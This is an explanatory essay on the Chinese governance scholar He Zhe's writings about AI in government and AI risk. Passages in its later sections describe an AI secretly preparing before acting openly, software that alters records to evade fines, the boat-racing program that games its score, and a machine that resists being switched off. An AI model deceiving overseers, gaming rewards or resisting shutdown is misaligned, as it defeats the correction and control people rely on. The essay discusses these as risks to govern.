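# He Zhe of the Central Party School on AI, state governance and AI risk

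## He Zhe's career and theory of the network society

He Zhe (何哲) is a Chinese scholar of state governance at the Central Party School (National Academy of Governance) in Beijing, the Communist Party's highest school for training officials. Since 2016, He Zhe has written in Chinese academic journals about how artificial intelligence changes government, what dangers advanced AI could pose to humanity, and how to govern it. This work builds on an older interest in the "network society", a society whose work, communication and power run through digital networks, and in how such a society affects a state that developed without those networks.

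The public record of He Zhe's career is thin. In 2025 the Chinese journal *E-Government* (电子政务) published *DeepSeek突破背后的人工智能发展与治理变革* ("AI development and governance change behind the DeepSeek breakthrough"), a feature on the AI company DeepSeek that included comments by He Zhe. The author note describes He Zhe as a professor and doctoral supervisor in the School's department of state governance. A 2024 article gives the same department as He Zhe's address. Neither lists a degree or an earlier job.

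The 2025 note also lists a grant, number 21BZZ041, from the National Social Science Fund, the state's main funder of social research. The grant's title translates as "Research on the new information technology revolution and change in the state governance system". It is a "general project", the fund's ordinary category, so it probably funded a question that a scholar proposed, not a commission to draft policy. The title suggests a study of how technology changes the governance system itself, rather than of better software for government offices.

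### The Central Party School

The School dates from the early 1930s and trains the Party's officials, known as cadres. It has about 1,300 students, answers to the Party's Central Committee and ranks as a ministry. Mao Zedong was once its president, and Cai Qi, who ranks fifth in the Party leadership, has held the post since June 2026. The second half of the School's name comes from a separate college for senior and mid-level civil servants, which opened in 1994 under the State Council, China's cabinet. Xi Jinping's 2018 reorganisation merged that college into the School, which kept the college's name for outside use and now trains both Party and government officials.

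A journal article by a Central Party School professor has no legal force, despite the author's affiliation, because Party policy comes from the Central Committee and the bodies under it. The DeepSeek feature is a good example.

The editors published He Zhe's comments alongside an essay by Qiu Lin of the Chinese University of Hong Kong, who forecasts that AI civil servants will take over most government work and leave only a few humans to supervise them. The journal was collecting opinions, so the essay's inclusion does not show that the Party plans to staff the government this way.

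As a Party School professor, He Zhe also works inside the Party system. The School publishes the newspaper *Study Times* (学习时报), whose theory pages took up the "social management" of an unruly internet, according to the China Media Project, a research group that follows Chinese media. Leaders and commentators had been discussing that concept since about 2009. Its premise is that the Party can handle social change by managing better within the existing political system, without fundamental reform. He Zhe's work stays within similar limits. He Zhe can argue that the state needs to change for new conditions, but takes the Party's leadership of that state as given. The post also brings He Zhe close to officials, but that is not evidence that they act on He Zhe's writing.

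### What "state governance" means

The Chinese term 国家治理, "state governance", is broader than the English "government". Official vocabulary moved over the decades from "rule" to "management" to "governance", which covers how the Party, government, market and society run the country together.

He Zhe gives his own definition of state governance theory in *论新时代中国特色社会主义国家治理理论体系的构建* (2024), an article on how to build such a theory. He treats it as a new field, distinct from political science, sociology, economics and public administration, because it takes the state's point of view and exists to serve the country's development. Its core question is how the Party leads all public institutions and keeps improving the relations between government, market and society, so as to raise living standards, strengthen the country and achieve national rejuvenation.

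That question has a built-in goal and takes Party leadership as fixed. The arrangement of institutions under the Party can vary, as can the boundary between government, market and society. He Zhe then sets the theory five tasks. It should keep to Marxist principles, inherit traditional Chinese thought on governing, borrow from other civilisations, deal with the opportunities and challenges of new technological and social conditions, and solve problems as they come up in practice. Technology comes under the fourth task, as a condition the state has to respond to rather than just equipment it may choose to buy.

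The word "state" also needs defining. Chen Guoquan (2026), in *广义政府理论* ("A theory of broad government"), points out that Western political science usually counts legislatures, executives and courts as the state and places parties in society. Chen argues that this division fails in China because the Party holds supreme power and commands the armed forces. Chen does not count all 5.2 million Party organisations as part of the state, however, and places Party cells in companies, associations and neighbourhoods in society. The Central Committee and the local Party committees, from province down to township, do count as part of the state, because they have public responsibilities and civil servants staff them. Chen calls these committees, together with the institutions in the constitution, "broad government".

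Chen's theory clearly describes the hierarchy that a network would have to disturb. A local government executes the decisions of the level above and makes decisions for the level below, so every middle level depends on what comes up from below and down from above. Chen is not writing about He Zhe, however, and it would be a mistake to read the theory back into He Zhe's earlier work.

### What a network society is

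The Chinese phrase 网络社会 ("network society") can mean either a type of social structure or social life in cyberspace. Zheng Zhongyu and He Mingsheng (a different scholar from He Zhe) distinguish the two meanings in *“网络社会”的概念辨析* ("An analysis of the concept of 'network society'"). If the phrase means social life online, the state can govern it with an internet regulator, but in the structural sense it covers society as a whole, including schools, hospitals, tax offices and Party committees.

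He Zhe appears to use the phrase "network society" in the structural sense. The title of the book *网络社会时代的挑战、适应与治理转型* translates as "Challenges, adaptation and governance transformation in the age of the network society", and the title of the article *网络文明时代的人类社会形态与秩序构建* refers to the form of human society and the building of order in an age of "network civilisation". Both titles describe an age rather than websites. The book's title also lists challenges before adaptation and governance transformation, which fits the 2024 article, where new conditions challenge the state and the state has to respond.

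The structural sense owes much to the sociologist Manuel Castells. *The Network Society* describes a transformation that began with the information technologies of the 1970s and spread unevenly around the world. Castells insists that technology does not determine society. People shape technology according to their needs, values and interests, as internet users have done. This is an important qualification for any theory that derives changes in the state from changes in technology. On his view, the same network could support quite different political arrangements, so the claim that the state must change leaves open what it must change into.

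*数字时代多社会形态叠加与新公共性的再思索* (Li Youmei, 2025), an article on overlapping forms of society in the digital era, gives a second reason to doubt talk of an "age". Li argues that several kinds of society exist in China at the same time, and that the risks of each amplify those of the others. In Li's account, China's development has been "parallel", meaning that changes that came one after another elsewhere were compressed into a short period. If Li is right, there is no date on which the old society ends and the network society begins. A county government may have to serve some residents who do everything by phone and others who need staff at a counter.

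### How networks move power

He Zhe's 2024 definition names technology as a challenge to state governance. Other scholars have described in more detail how the challenge works.

In a hierarchy, reports travel up and orders travel down, and an office in the middle has influence partly because it sees things that its superiors and subordinates do not. Digital networks let people bypass that office, so a local complaint can reach a national audience before the office has written its report. Wang Fang's *论政府主导下的网络社会治理* ("On government-led governance of the network society") describes a cross-border system in which money, information, opinions, emotions and ideas gather and move very quickly.

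Chin (2019) argues in *Internet Governance in China* that the internet and social media have decentralised authority over networking. Governments face a huge volume of communication, as well as private companies and civil society organisations that now make governing decisions of their own. For example, a platform does something close to regulation when it decides which posts to remove or which sellers to admit.

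Mei Lirun (2023) takes this further in *人工智能企业的权力生产及其政治影响*, an article on how AI companies produce power. Data and algorithms become sources of power, and AI companies benefit both because they own the technology and because the state relies on them for technical help with governing. Mei thinks this could turn a system with one centre of power into one with several, and could also separate power from responsibility. When an algorithm makes a mistake, the company and the government agency can blame each other, and the algorithm may be too opaque to establish who is at fault. Whether this happens depends, in Mei's view, on how the state's technical strength compares with the companies' and on how dependent the state becomes on them.

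These arguments are mostly conceptual, but Chen Jing, Huang Cui and Su Jun (2024) provide a case from inside government. In *数字技术赋能与协同治理网络*, they studied the bodies that govern the environment in one Chinese city, which they call J. They combined fieldwork with social network analysis, which maps who has ties to whom, and looked separately at relations of power and cooperation. Both changed with digital technology. The technology increased the bodies' capacity to govern and lead, while pooled information, new ways of working together, and stronger incentives and monitoring changed how they cooperated.

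This is decent evidence that tools and structure are hard to separate, because relations between the city's offices shifted when it brought in technology. But it covers only one city and one policy area. It also gives little support to the idea that networks flatten hierarchies, since better monitoring can just as easily strengthen whoever does the monitoring.

### Why new tools are not enough

The most natural reading of He Zhe's position is that a state that only digitises its existing offices does not address the main problem, because the core question of state governance concerns the relations between government, market and society, and networks change those relations. This reading is a reconstruction that combines the 2024 definition with the subject of the grant, but it goes only a little beyond them.

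In his comments on DeepSeek, He Zhe expects people to connect to general-purpose AI models through wearable devices and brain interfaces, and to accept humanoid robots connected to these models. But he thinks that if every digital device were connected, so that a robot dog or even a tree could talk with people and was cleverer than they are, this would seriously challenge ordinary life and the existing social order. He asks for laws and rules, case by case.

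A parks department could buy the sensors and the model subscription for the tree tomorrow and would then have the tools it needs. Somebody would still have to decide whether the tree may join the network, what it may say to a child, and who answers for any bad advice it gives. The gap is in the allocation of powers, because a parks department has no obvious authority over a language model and an internet regulator has none over trees. He Zhe's remedy of case-by-case rules is modest next to his diagnosis. It leaves most of the state as it is, and the rules could fall behind if new kinds of connected object arrive faster than legislators can discuss them.

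China has already reorganised its government once in response to the internet. In an interview with Xu Ye, Zhang Zhi'an recalls that the industry ministry, the State Council's information office and the broadcasting regulator used to share control inefficiently, an arrangement Chinese speakers liken to nine dragons managing the waters. The state then gave the main authority to a single internet information office, backed by a powerful Party leading group. Zhang considers this progress but worries about monopoly and over-centralisation. A new structure therefore need not be a looser one, since the state responded here to a decentralising technology by centralising.

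### The case for keeping the state at the centre

Wang Fang would approve of the direction, but raises the most direct objection to theories of this kind. Much of the literature on governing a network society recommends that many participants communicate flexibly and cooperate as equals. Wang replies that participants in various countries are not equal in practice, and that insisting too much on equality slows decisions and weakens implementation. Wang argues that the state should stay at the centre and develop new tools and strategies for working with everyone else. On this view, the government needs better methods of coordination far more than a new distribution of power.

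The objection seriously weakens "network governance", a Western theory in which public bodies, companies and associations share the work of governing. Chinese scholars of the theory concede part of the objection. Jiang Xiaoping and Tian Zhao (2017), in *网络化治理在中国的行政生态环境缺陷与改善途径*, discuss whether the theory is a sharp tool or a blunt one in China, and list the problems with applying it there: defective arrangements for cooperation, high costs where social trust is weak, poor channels between the parties, and interests too scattered to sustain a joint effort. They propose improving these conditions by building trust, widening participation, strengthening the mechanisms for cooperation and evaluating results.

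He Zhe could more easily reply that equality among participants is not part of the 2024 definition, under which the Party leads and the relations beneath it change. He and Wang therefore disagree less than their starting points suggest, and their remaining disagreement is over how far the reorganisation has to go. Wang's warning about slow decisions still applies to any reform that adds participants without specifying who makes the final decision.

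Suo Liming and Wei Hening (2026), in *平台跃迁* ("The platform leap"), suggest that the choice between a central state and a network of equals may be out of date. They argue that scholars have concentrated on managing networks better and have missed the platforms inside them, which have grown from background tools into the main means of governance. A platform can have many participants but only one operator, and then it matters a good deal whether that operator is a government department or one of the companies that worry Mei.

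## How AI should change government: writings from 2016

He Zhe turned to artificial intelligence in 2016 with *人工智能时代的政府适应与转型* ("Government adaptation and transformation in the age of AI"), an article in the journal *行政管理改革* ("Administrative Reform"). Its title reuses "adaptation" and "transformation" from the title of He Zhe's book on the network society, replacing networks with AI. A tax office adapts when it buys software to draft its letters, but it transforms only if the software changes what the office decides or who decides it.

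The article appeared a few months after the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, and years before chatbots could draft a passable official notice. He Zhe was early, but the Chinese government was already interested in AI. *對中國人工智慧科技發展的探討*, a Taiwanese study of China's AI development, lists the relevant policy documents. In July 2015 the State Council named AI as one of eleven fields for "Internet Plus", its programme for spreading internet technology through the economy. In March 2016 the thirteenth five-year plan became the first to mention AI by name. Those documents mostly promote AI as an industry, whereas He Zhe's article, judging by its title, is about how government itself has to change.

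### What a government would have to change

The two words in the title don't specify particular reforms, and later Chinese scholars have specified them in different ways. Song Hualin and Meng Limian (2018), two lawyers at Nankai University, write in *人工智能在行政治理中的作用及其法律控制* ("The role of AI in administrative governance and its legal control") that AI can help administrators make rules, form policy and decide individual cases.

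These are very different jobs. Software that sorts ten thousand public comments on a draft regulation saves officials some reading. Software that forecasts how many school places a district will need influences where the money goes, though a council or a mayor can still reject the forecast. Software that decides a permit application exercises public power over a particular person. Song and Meng accept all three in principle, but they think AI is suitable only for some uses and want due process around it. Besides discrimination, security and privacy, they list the danger that AI may weaken the government's own capacity for control, which people who argue for efficiency tend to overlook.

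Hu Dengfeng, Wu Hao and Wang Jiayi (2025) take up He Zhe's theme of adaptation in *人工智能时代政府适应性治理研究* ("Adaptive governance by government in the age of AI"). They argue that governments must change their technology, institutions and values together. Changing technology alone is dangerous, in their view, because algorithms and data monopolies change who holds authority and could produce what they call a "technological Leviathan". They recommend flexible legislation and new forms of organisation because institutions built on command and control respond too slowly. They also argue that fairness, transparency and concern for people should limit the pursuit of efficiency.

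Flexible legislation is close to the case-by-case rules that He Zhe recommended in 2025. A government can correct a flexible rule quickly after a mistake, but citizens can rely on the rule less if it keeps changing.

He Zhe's 2024 definition describes the state as responding to new technology, but Hu and colleagues conclude that China has in practice absorbed technology into its governance system, and that technology now drives change from inside. If they are right, "adaptation" is a slightly misleading word, because the government helps produce the technology it adapts to. For example, a ministry that orders a system to detect illegal building has some choice about how intrusive that system will be.

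Ten years after He Zhe's article, official practice looks more like adaptation than transformation. Alibaba Cloud's *数字政府2.0* ("Digital government 2.0"), a March 2026 slide deck on a Fujian provincial government site, lists four areas for large AI models in government: public services, social governance, office work and decision support. Most of the tasks are modest. The models answer questions, help residents with applications, draft documents, find data, route files, assist inspectors and warn of disasters. The word "assist" recurs throughout the list, even though Alibaba Cloud sells such systems and has no reason to understate their role. The deck also quotes China's fifteenth five-year plan, which calls for deploying these models in a safe, steady and orderly way.

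### Reading the American strategy

A second article is titled *通向人工智能时代——兼论美国人工智能战略方向及对中国人工智能战略的借鉴* ("Toward the age of AI, with a discussion of the direction of US AI strategy and its lessons for China's"). The last part of the title treats the United States as a source of useful experience as well as a rival, which fits the 2024 article's advice to borrow from other civilisations.

"US AI strategy" in this period probably refers to two documents that the Obama administration released together in 2016. The White House announcement, *The Administration's Report on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, describes both. *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* covered policy, including the use of AI for social good and in government operations, and how to adapt rules on products such as automated vehicles to protect the public without stopping innovation. It also covered how to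 keep AI applications fair, safe and governable, and how to train a skilled and diverse workforce. The *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* set priorities for federally funded research.

For a scholar of state governance, the policy report is the more useful document. It describes the government as a user of AI, a regulator of other people's AI and a trainer of workers, and these roles can conflict. An agency that depends on a company's model to process its files may be reluctant to regulate that company strictly. The research plan is less useful on this point because even an excellent list of funding priorities may not change how government offices work.

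China's State Council issued its own *New Generation AI Development Plan* in July 2017, with a three-step strategy to make China the world's primary AI innovation centre by 2030. According to China-US Focus, a website on US-China relations, the plan resembles the Obama-era policies. Both include long-term investment, closer cooperation between government and companies, and the training of top engineers.

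In *我国人工智能如何实现战略突破* ("How China's AI can achieve a strategic breakthrough"), Jiang Fengguang, Xiong Bolong and Zhang Chao (2020) make a more careful comparison of the American research plan of 2016 and its 2019 update with two Chinese white papers, one on AI in general and one on technical standards. They chose the white papers because these can be matched with the American plans on research foundations, research fields and applications. They describe China as keeping closely in step with the rest of the world, but find that each country's documents have distinct features.

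The evidence doesn't show that the White House influenced the State Council through He Zhe. Two governments looking at the same technology in the same two years would probably both decide to fund research and train engineers, and China had its own earlier documents to build on. Besides Internet Plus, the "Made in China 2025" plan of May 2015 had already made intelligent manufacturing its main direction. Even if the drafters in Beijing did borrow from Washington, they could read the American reports themselves and didn't need to learn about them from an academic article.

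American policy has since put more weight on the government's own use of AI. According to Alibaba Cloud's 2026 deck, the White House told federal agencies in April 2025 to appoint chief AI officers and draw up strategies for expanding their use of AI. The deck includes this in a survey of digital government reforms around the world, so the practice of looking to America for lessons has continued since the documents of 2016.

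### May a machine govern people?

In 2018 He Zhe published *人工智能会形成新的专制吗？* ("Will AI give rise to a new despotism?") in the journal of the Tianjin Party School. The subtitle refers to the history and future of human politics. The question covers both the fear that machines will rule and the quite different fear that a few people will rule through machines and become much harder to oppose. The second would not require very advanced AI.

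He Zhe takes Party leadership as given, and it rules out the first of these at the highest level. But it doesn't settle whether software may fine a driver or close a restaurant, and most people deal with the state through decisions at that lower level.

Current official language has the same gap. China News Service's *人工智能向何处去？* (2026) reports that Xi Jinping, speaking at the World AI Conference on 17 July 2026, asked how to guarantee safety once algorithms take part in decisions. He called for laws, technical monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response so that AI always stays under human control. These measures are a sensible answer to the fear that machines will rule, but they do much less about officials using machines to rule, because a system can be fully under an official's control and still give members of the public no chance to object.

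Administrative ethics, the study of the moral duties that come with public power, is better suited to addressing that second fear. Zhang Xuefan and Jiang Zhongnan (2022) apply it to digital government in *公共行政的数字阴影* ("The digital shadow of public administration"). They sort the conflicts between digital means and public ends into four types: instrumental rationality, rule by experts, decision-making without people, and the "end of theory". The last usually means the belief that enough data makes explanation unnecessary. In their view, these conflicts directly affect whether officials and the public can hold a digital government to account.

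These types are harder to tell apart in practice than in theory. A department might adopt a scoring system because it is quick, let the engineers choose the threshold, stop reading the files, and then tell applicants that the score is the reason for its decision. It would then have all four problems, even though no one there had decided that a machine should govern.

### A refused allowance

A city's software could wrongly refuse a 72-year-old woman a low-income allowance even if it copied every record correctly. It might check her age, pension and household register, find her son's salary at the same address, and refuse her within seconds, although he had moved out two years earlier without changing his registration.

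A machine can do some of this work, such as confirming her age, adding up her pension and comparing the total with the limit. But somebody has to ask her whether her son actually supports her, because the answer isn't in the register.

In *数字赋能政府监管的法治风险及其因应* ("Rule-of-law risks of digitally empowered regulation and responses to them"), the law professor Zhang Qingbo (2025) sets out requirements for government regulation that also apply well to benefits. Under these, the city should collect only the data it needs and share it only for a specific purpose, which raises a question about how the allowance office got the son's salary. The system should tell her her rights and include a step where she can state her case. She should be able to refuse a purely automated decision. The city should also test and audit the algorithm, have people verify its results, check it for discrimination, and keep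 records that let someone reconstruct what happened.

The built-in pause is probably the most valuable item on the list. Asking her "Does your son live with you?" before refusing her would have solved the problem in a minute. If she got an explanation after the refusal, she would learn that her household income was too high but would still have to find out how to appeal.

Human review can also fail. In *行政裁量中的技术控制* ("Technical control in administrative discretion"), Liu Xing (2022) studies digital systems that help officials exercise discretion, the freedom to choose between lawful outcomes. These systems make decisions more consistent, but they may sacrifice justice in individual cases, and officials can come to depend on them. An official who has approved two hundred correct refusals in a week will not check the next one carefully. Liu proposes defining by law where these systems may operate,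 requiring due process for applicants, and designing the work so that people and software check each other.

The official documents that Liu cites are cautious on this point too. In January 2019 the State Council's General Office called for intelligent systems to assist discretion in law enforcement. Two years later the environment ministry wanted discretion to gradually become electronic, a looser phrase that could cover much more.

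The software company and the department may well blame each other, as Mei Lirun feared. But if moral duties come with public power, the department has to answer to the woman, because only it can grant or refuse her allowance. It can pursue the company afterwards under their contract.

A fair reply is that human clerks are also slow, biased and sometimes corrupt. Zhang Qingbo accepts that digital tools make regulation faster, more precise and more consistent, and remove favouritism and emotion. One way to keep most of those gains is to let the software approve applications alone but require an official to sign every refusal. The city would lose some money to wrong approvals, but that seems better than leaving a pensioner without income for several months, at least where the sums are small and fraud is rare.

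### Qiu Lin's AI civil servants

Qiu Lin, whose essay appeared beside He Zhe's comments in *E-Government*, would go much further. Qiu expects that, with cheap, open models such as DeepSeek's, every citizen will have a personal model that communicates with a model in every department. Services would be tailored to each person, and AI would run the tax department and monitor the budget. The government would become something like a technology platform, providing infrastructure, setting ethical rules and supervising the systems.

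The remaining humans would form an ethics committee to write the rules that AI must follow, check its decisions in new situations, and step in when it could not decide. Qiu expects large job losses and five to ten years of psychological strain, but also savings that the state could spend on schools, health care and welfare.

The main evidence is a report that Shenzhen's government had connected DeepSeek to its systems and introduced 70 "AI civil servants". Qiu writes that they draft documents, answer enquiries, identify violations and prepare contingency plans, and that they finish in two minutes what used to take two days. If that means two eight-hour working days, they are 480 times faster. But Qiu presents the deployment only as something reported, names no source, and gives no error rate or count of posts eliminated. The figure of 70 also means little, since a city can call any program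 a civil servant. Drafting and answering enquiries are the same kind of assisting work that Alibaba Cloud lists a year later, so the Shenzhen case is better evidence that AI can assist staff quickly than that a government could run without them.

Qiu also praises Elon Musk's team for using AI to find 300-year-olds still drawing American welfare payments, but this example supports the opposite conclusion. An age of 300 in a database is more likely to come from a wrong or missing date than from fraud, and a system that cut off payments on such evidence would make the same error as the system that refused the woman her allowance.

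The committee's size is also a problem. Suppose a city's software handles 100,000 applications for one benefit in a year and refuses 20,000. If an official spends half an hour reviewing each refusal, the work takes 10,000 hours, or about six people working full time. The city would need far more people to process every application by hand, so Qiu is right that staff numbers could fall a long way. But those six people would cover only one benefit, and a small ethics committee for the whole government could only write general rules and look at a sample.

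The June 2025 China Daily article *Can machines do the work of civil servants?*, which Qiu's university lists among its media coverage, gives people a somewhat larger role. It describes them as supervisors, ethical stewards and final arbiters in complex decisions, and calls for ethics committees to audit AI systems and for governments to revise their regulations. The difficulty is in deciding which decisions are complex. The software treated the woman's application as simple, so it would never have reached an arbiter.

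Both texts also warn against assuming that AI will always serve people, a belief they compare to the old idea that the universe revolves around the Earth. Qiu thinks that AI more intelligent than humans will develop motives of its own, and relies on the ethics committee to keep it serving society. This conflicts with the rest of the forecast, in which Qiu would hand the budget, the tax system and most daily administration to AI. A few people would have to notice if AI began to act for itself, while relying on the same systems for most of what they knew about the government.

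## A human security system and AI's social risks: 2018 to 2020

Under Qiu's forecast, a handful of officials would oversee AI that might have purposes of its own. He Zhe had addressed that danger on a larger scale some years earlier in *人工智能时代的人类安全体系构建初探* ("A first exploration of building a human security system for the age of AI"), which apparently appeared in *E-Government* in 2018. A second article, *人工智能技术的社会风险与治理* ("The social risks of AI technology and their governance"), seems to have appeared there in 2020.

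The papers' titles are easier to establish than the details of their arguments, so any account of the arguments is partly a reconstruction. The first title identifies humanity as the party at risk, whereas most of He Zhe's work concerns one state. The proposed remedy is a system, presumably because no single safeguard would be enough. He Zhe uses "human security" to mean the safety of the species from advanced AI, while the United Nations uses it to mean protecting individual people from hunger, disease and violence.

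### Routes to danger

Chinese writers of the period described several ways in which AI could endanger humanity, and each calls for different safeguards.

The best-known scenario is runaway self-improvement. Wang Yanyu, who studies science strategy at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, describes the philosopher David Chalmers's version in a survey of the field, *人工智能风险研究* ("AI risk research", 2020). In it, an AI builds a slightly more capable AI, which builds another, and after enough generations one is a superintelligence. Wang also relays the philosopher Nick Bostrom's scenario, in which an AI passes a critical threshold, improves itself, prepares in secret and then acts openly.

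Chalmers's argument only works if the gains in ability hold up from one redesign to the next, which depends on the engineering. If the first redesign adds 10 points of ability and each later one adds half as much as the one before, the gains are 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, and they never add up to more than 20, however many generations follow.

A second route doesn't require superintelligence. Wang cites Liu Yidong, who has studied "knowledge that leads to destruction" (致毁知识) since 1999. Liu thinks AI could threaten human safety by producing such knowledge well before it surpasses people in every respect. Wang's examples are a method that had found nearly 6,000 unknown viruses by March 2018 and "robot chemists" that look for new substances. The AI in these cases needs no goals of its own, because a person with bad intentions can supply them.

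Jeff Ding's *The Bostrom of China?* (2018) summarises an essay in which Zhao Tingyang, a philosopher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, calls superintelligence an existential risk. Zhao wants humanity to have boundless energy first, for example from extremely efficient solar power, so that people and machines don't have to compete for resources. On this view, conflict could arise without malice if a data centre and a city both needed the same electricity.

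Wang's own route is a change in the AI's goals. Wang distinguishes two kinds of "strong AI". The first becomes conscious and sets out to control humanity, which Wang considers more a philosophical idea than a scientific one. The second can adjust or replace its goals and act on the new ones, and Wang thinks it will probably appear, given enough time. It might change its goals by rewriting its own code, learning from other machines, or applying what it has learned to a situation its designers never considered.

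### What a security system would need

He Zhe's title doesn't name the parts of the human security system. Such a system would probably need most of the safeguards that other writers proposed against the same dangers.

The earliest safeguard would be a ban on some research, which could keep a dangerous technique from ever existing. Wang wants governments to draw red lines around dangerous research and enforce them with fines, loss of funding and criminal prosecution. But Wang admits that people often can't tell beforehand whether a new technique will do harm. Many scientists also believe that research should have no forbidden zones, so they may not help draw the lines.

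Companies could police themselves at less cost to the state. Wang would encourage unions and employees to put pressure on managers, as Google's staff did in 2018 over Project Maven, an American military AI programme. Google decided to leave the project after 2019. But Amazon was promoting its image recognition to the Pentagon and Microsoft had cloud contracts with the American government, so the protest changed what Google did but had little effect on the supply of military AI. Employee pressure works best when no other company can do the work.

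Another part would be an emergency stop. In Ding's summary, Zhao proposes a kind of bomb inside the AI that destroys it if it tries to modify its own programming. The developer would presumably install this, and it should stop an AI from removing its own restrictions. The trigger would be hard to design because many AI systems learn by changing the numbers inside them, so a crude trigger would go off during ordinary training. A better one would have to distinguish learning a skill from acquiring a new goal, and work in every copy of the AI.

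States also have to restrain each other, or each will fear that its rivals are building what it has banned. Zhao proposes a new world politics modelled on *tianxia* (天下), "all under heaven", an old Chinese idea of a political order that includes everyone. Wang's account of autonomous weapons suggests that such an order is far off. In July 2018, about 2,400 researchers from more than 90 countries signed a declaration against lethal autonomous weapons. Two months later, at UN talks in Geneva, Russia, the United States, South Korea, Israel and Australia opposed formal negotiations on fully autonomous weapons.

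This last part is the most awkward for He Zhe, because his theory of state governance is meant to serve one country. A security system for humanity would sometimes require a state to give up an advantage, such as a powerful military AI, to benefit people it doesn't govern. Party leadership also has no authority over a laboratory in California, as it does over Chinese ministries when they are in dispute.

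### The social risks of 2020

The second article's list of risks appears to start with loss of privacy and competition for work and end with the failure of punishment to deter machines and the replacement of humans. In that order, AI becomes less like a tool that people use to spy on each other and more like an actor that competes with them for jobs, breaks rules and finally replaces them.

Privacy is the simplest case, because AI makes it easier to pry. Wang describes a Chinese platform called Kuai'a (快啊) that used AI to read the verification codes protecting people's accounts. It read thousands of codes a second with 98% accuracy and stole nearly a billion sets of personal data. The codes were meant to tell people from machines, so they stopped working once AI could read them. Wang points to the European Union's data protection law, which gives people a right to have their data erased and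 penalises violations. That works against a company that can be located, but a thief will ignore a request to erase data.

Competition for work is harder to regulate. A machine that does a job for less can take one worker's job and hold down the wages of those who stay. Zhang Min and Li Qian (2018), in *人工智能应用的安全风险及法律防控* ("Security risks of AI applications and their legal control"), propose that the law classify uses of AI as free, restricted or prohibited. This would work better for privacy than for jobs. A city can ban face recognition in school toilets, but no single use of AI causes mass unemployment, so banning any one use would save few jobs. Training and welfare seem more useful here, though they only help people cope with the competition.

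The replacement of humans could mean extinction, or that people gradually hand over everything that matters and can't take it back. The philosopher Han Shuifa (2019), in *人工智能时代的人文主义* ("Humanism in the age of AI"), accepts that a superintelligence might dominate, enslave or even exterminate people, but rejects pessimism about it. Han argues that people improve their own intellect as they build AI, and must from now on consciously promote their own evolution. The humans of the future may therefore differ a good deal from those of 2020, which makes it less clear what "replacement" would mean. However, machines may still improve faster than people do.

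The shift from "human security" in the first title to "social risks" in the second seems to mark a change of approach. Security suggests a threat that humanity must keep out. Social risks are more like pollution or traffic accidents, which a government expects to keep managing. The newer term also suits a scholar of state governance better, because ministries can act on wages and data but none is responsible for human survival.

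The change has a drawback, which Weng Chunlu, a doctoral student at the Central Party School, describes in *从二阶防控到四阶规避* ("From second-order control to fourth-order avoidance", 2025). Weng complains that research on AI safety has stayed within the general study of social risk, examining processes and results but neglecting who creates the risk and how the results affect the future. Weng asks readers to imagine an AI Chernobyl and design for it, with safety thresholds, worst-case planning and backup systems. Weng doesn't single out He Zhe, and the criticism would only partly apply to He's work, because the replacement of humans is hardly an ordinary social risk.

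The two approaches may also overlap more than they seem to. In *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, Bales (2025) explores how harms such as disinformation and the concentration of wealth and power could make each other worse until they amount to a catastrophe. For instance, people who lose their jobs may have less influence over the companies that replaced them, and disinformation could then make it harder for them to agree on a response. If harms do build on each other this way, a government that manages social risks well is also doing part of what a human security system is meant to do.

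### Why a fine may not stop a machine

The claim that punishment does not deter machines matters because so much law depends on deterrence. A threat works on someone who can understand the rule, can choose to follow it, and has something to lose.

Suppose a shopkeeper could earn 1,500 yuan from an illegal sale. The fine is 10,000 yuan and inspectors catch one such sale in five, so the expected cost is 2,000 yuan and a sensible shopkeeper refuses. Now suppose the shop is run by software designed to maximise sales. That objective doesn't include the fine, so the fine's expected cost to the software is zero, and would still be zero if the fine were tripled.

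The designers could add fines to the objective. The software would then decline the sale, unless it could lower the expected fine by avoiding detection. If altering the records halves the chance of detection to one in ten, the expected fine falls to 1,000 yuan and the sale becomes worthwhile again. People make this calculation too, but many also feel shame, fear prison or don't want to cheat their neighbours, while the software's objective includes only the money.

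Law has so far dealt with this by punishing people. In a press report reposted by the accountants' institute CICPA, the law scholar Guo Rui explains that laws normally address those who can follow them, meaning people and organisations. Zhang Min and Li Qian likewise insist that AI is a tool, and therefore an object of law and never a subject. Wang's survey gives the example of the New York stock market crash of 6 May 2010, which Wang attributes to a wave of automated selling set off by Navinder Singh Sarao's trading program. A federal court later ordered Sarao to pay more than $38 million.

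That works less well when the machine learned the behaviour by itself than when somebody intended it. OpenAI researchers once trained a program to play a boat-racing game, and it learned, without any engineer intending it, to score more by circling than by finishing the race, even as its boat caught fire and hit others. In the report that CICPA reposted, the philosopher Tian Haiping notes that a real system may have a developer, a manufacturer, an operator and a telecoms company behind it, and suggests naming a representative in advance to answer for any accident. This would at least get victims compensated and give one party a strong reason to test the system properly.

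The sensible response to the boat is to change how the game awards points and train the program again. This repair doesn't require the program to fear anything, so the failure of punishment is not much of a problem as long as people can still access the machine and correct it.

It becomes serious when they can't. Making AI fear loss would then give the law a way to deter it, but could also make it harder to control. A machine that minds being switched off has a reason to prevent it, and the emergency stop in a human security system depends on the machine not resisting. Keeping AI correctable and fining whoever profits from it seems the better choice.

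### He Zhe beside Zhao and Wang

Zhao, Wang and He Zhe all take the danger to humanity seriously, and they also discuss everyday harms. Ding lists Zhao's more immediate worries as unemployment, AI weapons, people becoming estranged from one another, and a paradox about self-driving cars. It was not unusual to discuss both kinds of risk together. Zhang Min and Li Qian covered threats to humanity, social order and the individual in a single 2018 article.

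Zhao, Wang and He Zhe differ over where to look for a remedy. Zhao goes furthest, looking to boundless energy and a new world politics, neither of which a government can deliver soon. Wang wants a new field of study, "machine risk studies", separate from AI ethics. More than 70 sets of ethical rules for AI already existed, and Wang thinks most were too vague to act on and carried no penalties. He Zhe's two titles emphasize building a system and governance, which makes institutions the main concern, much as in the writings on how AI should change government.

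The item about punishment may be He Zhe's most useful addition. Wang relies on fines and prosecution, which can be used against a hacker or a careless company but not against a machine that acts on goals nobody gave it, which is the kind of AI Wang expects. Wang doesn't seem to have taken this point from He Zhe, or to have had the chance to. The survey came out in August 2020, and its review of Chinese research on AI risk names nine scholars but not He Zhe.

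### Were the risks speculative?

A critic in 2018 could fairly have said that He Zhe was planning defences against something that did not exist. The best AI of the time played Go or recognised faces. A committee on the replacement of humanity by AI would have left officials less time to deal with wrongful arrests and stolen data, which were already happening.

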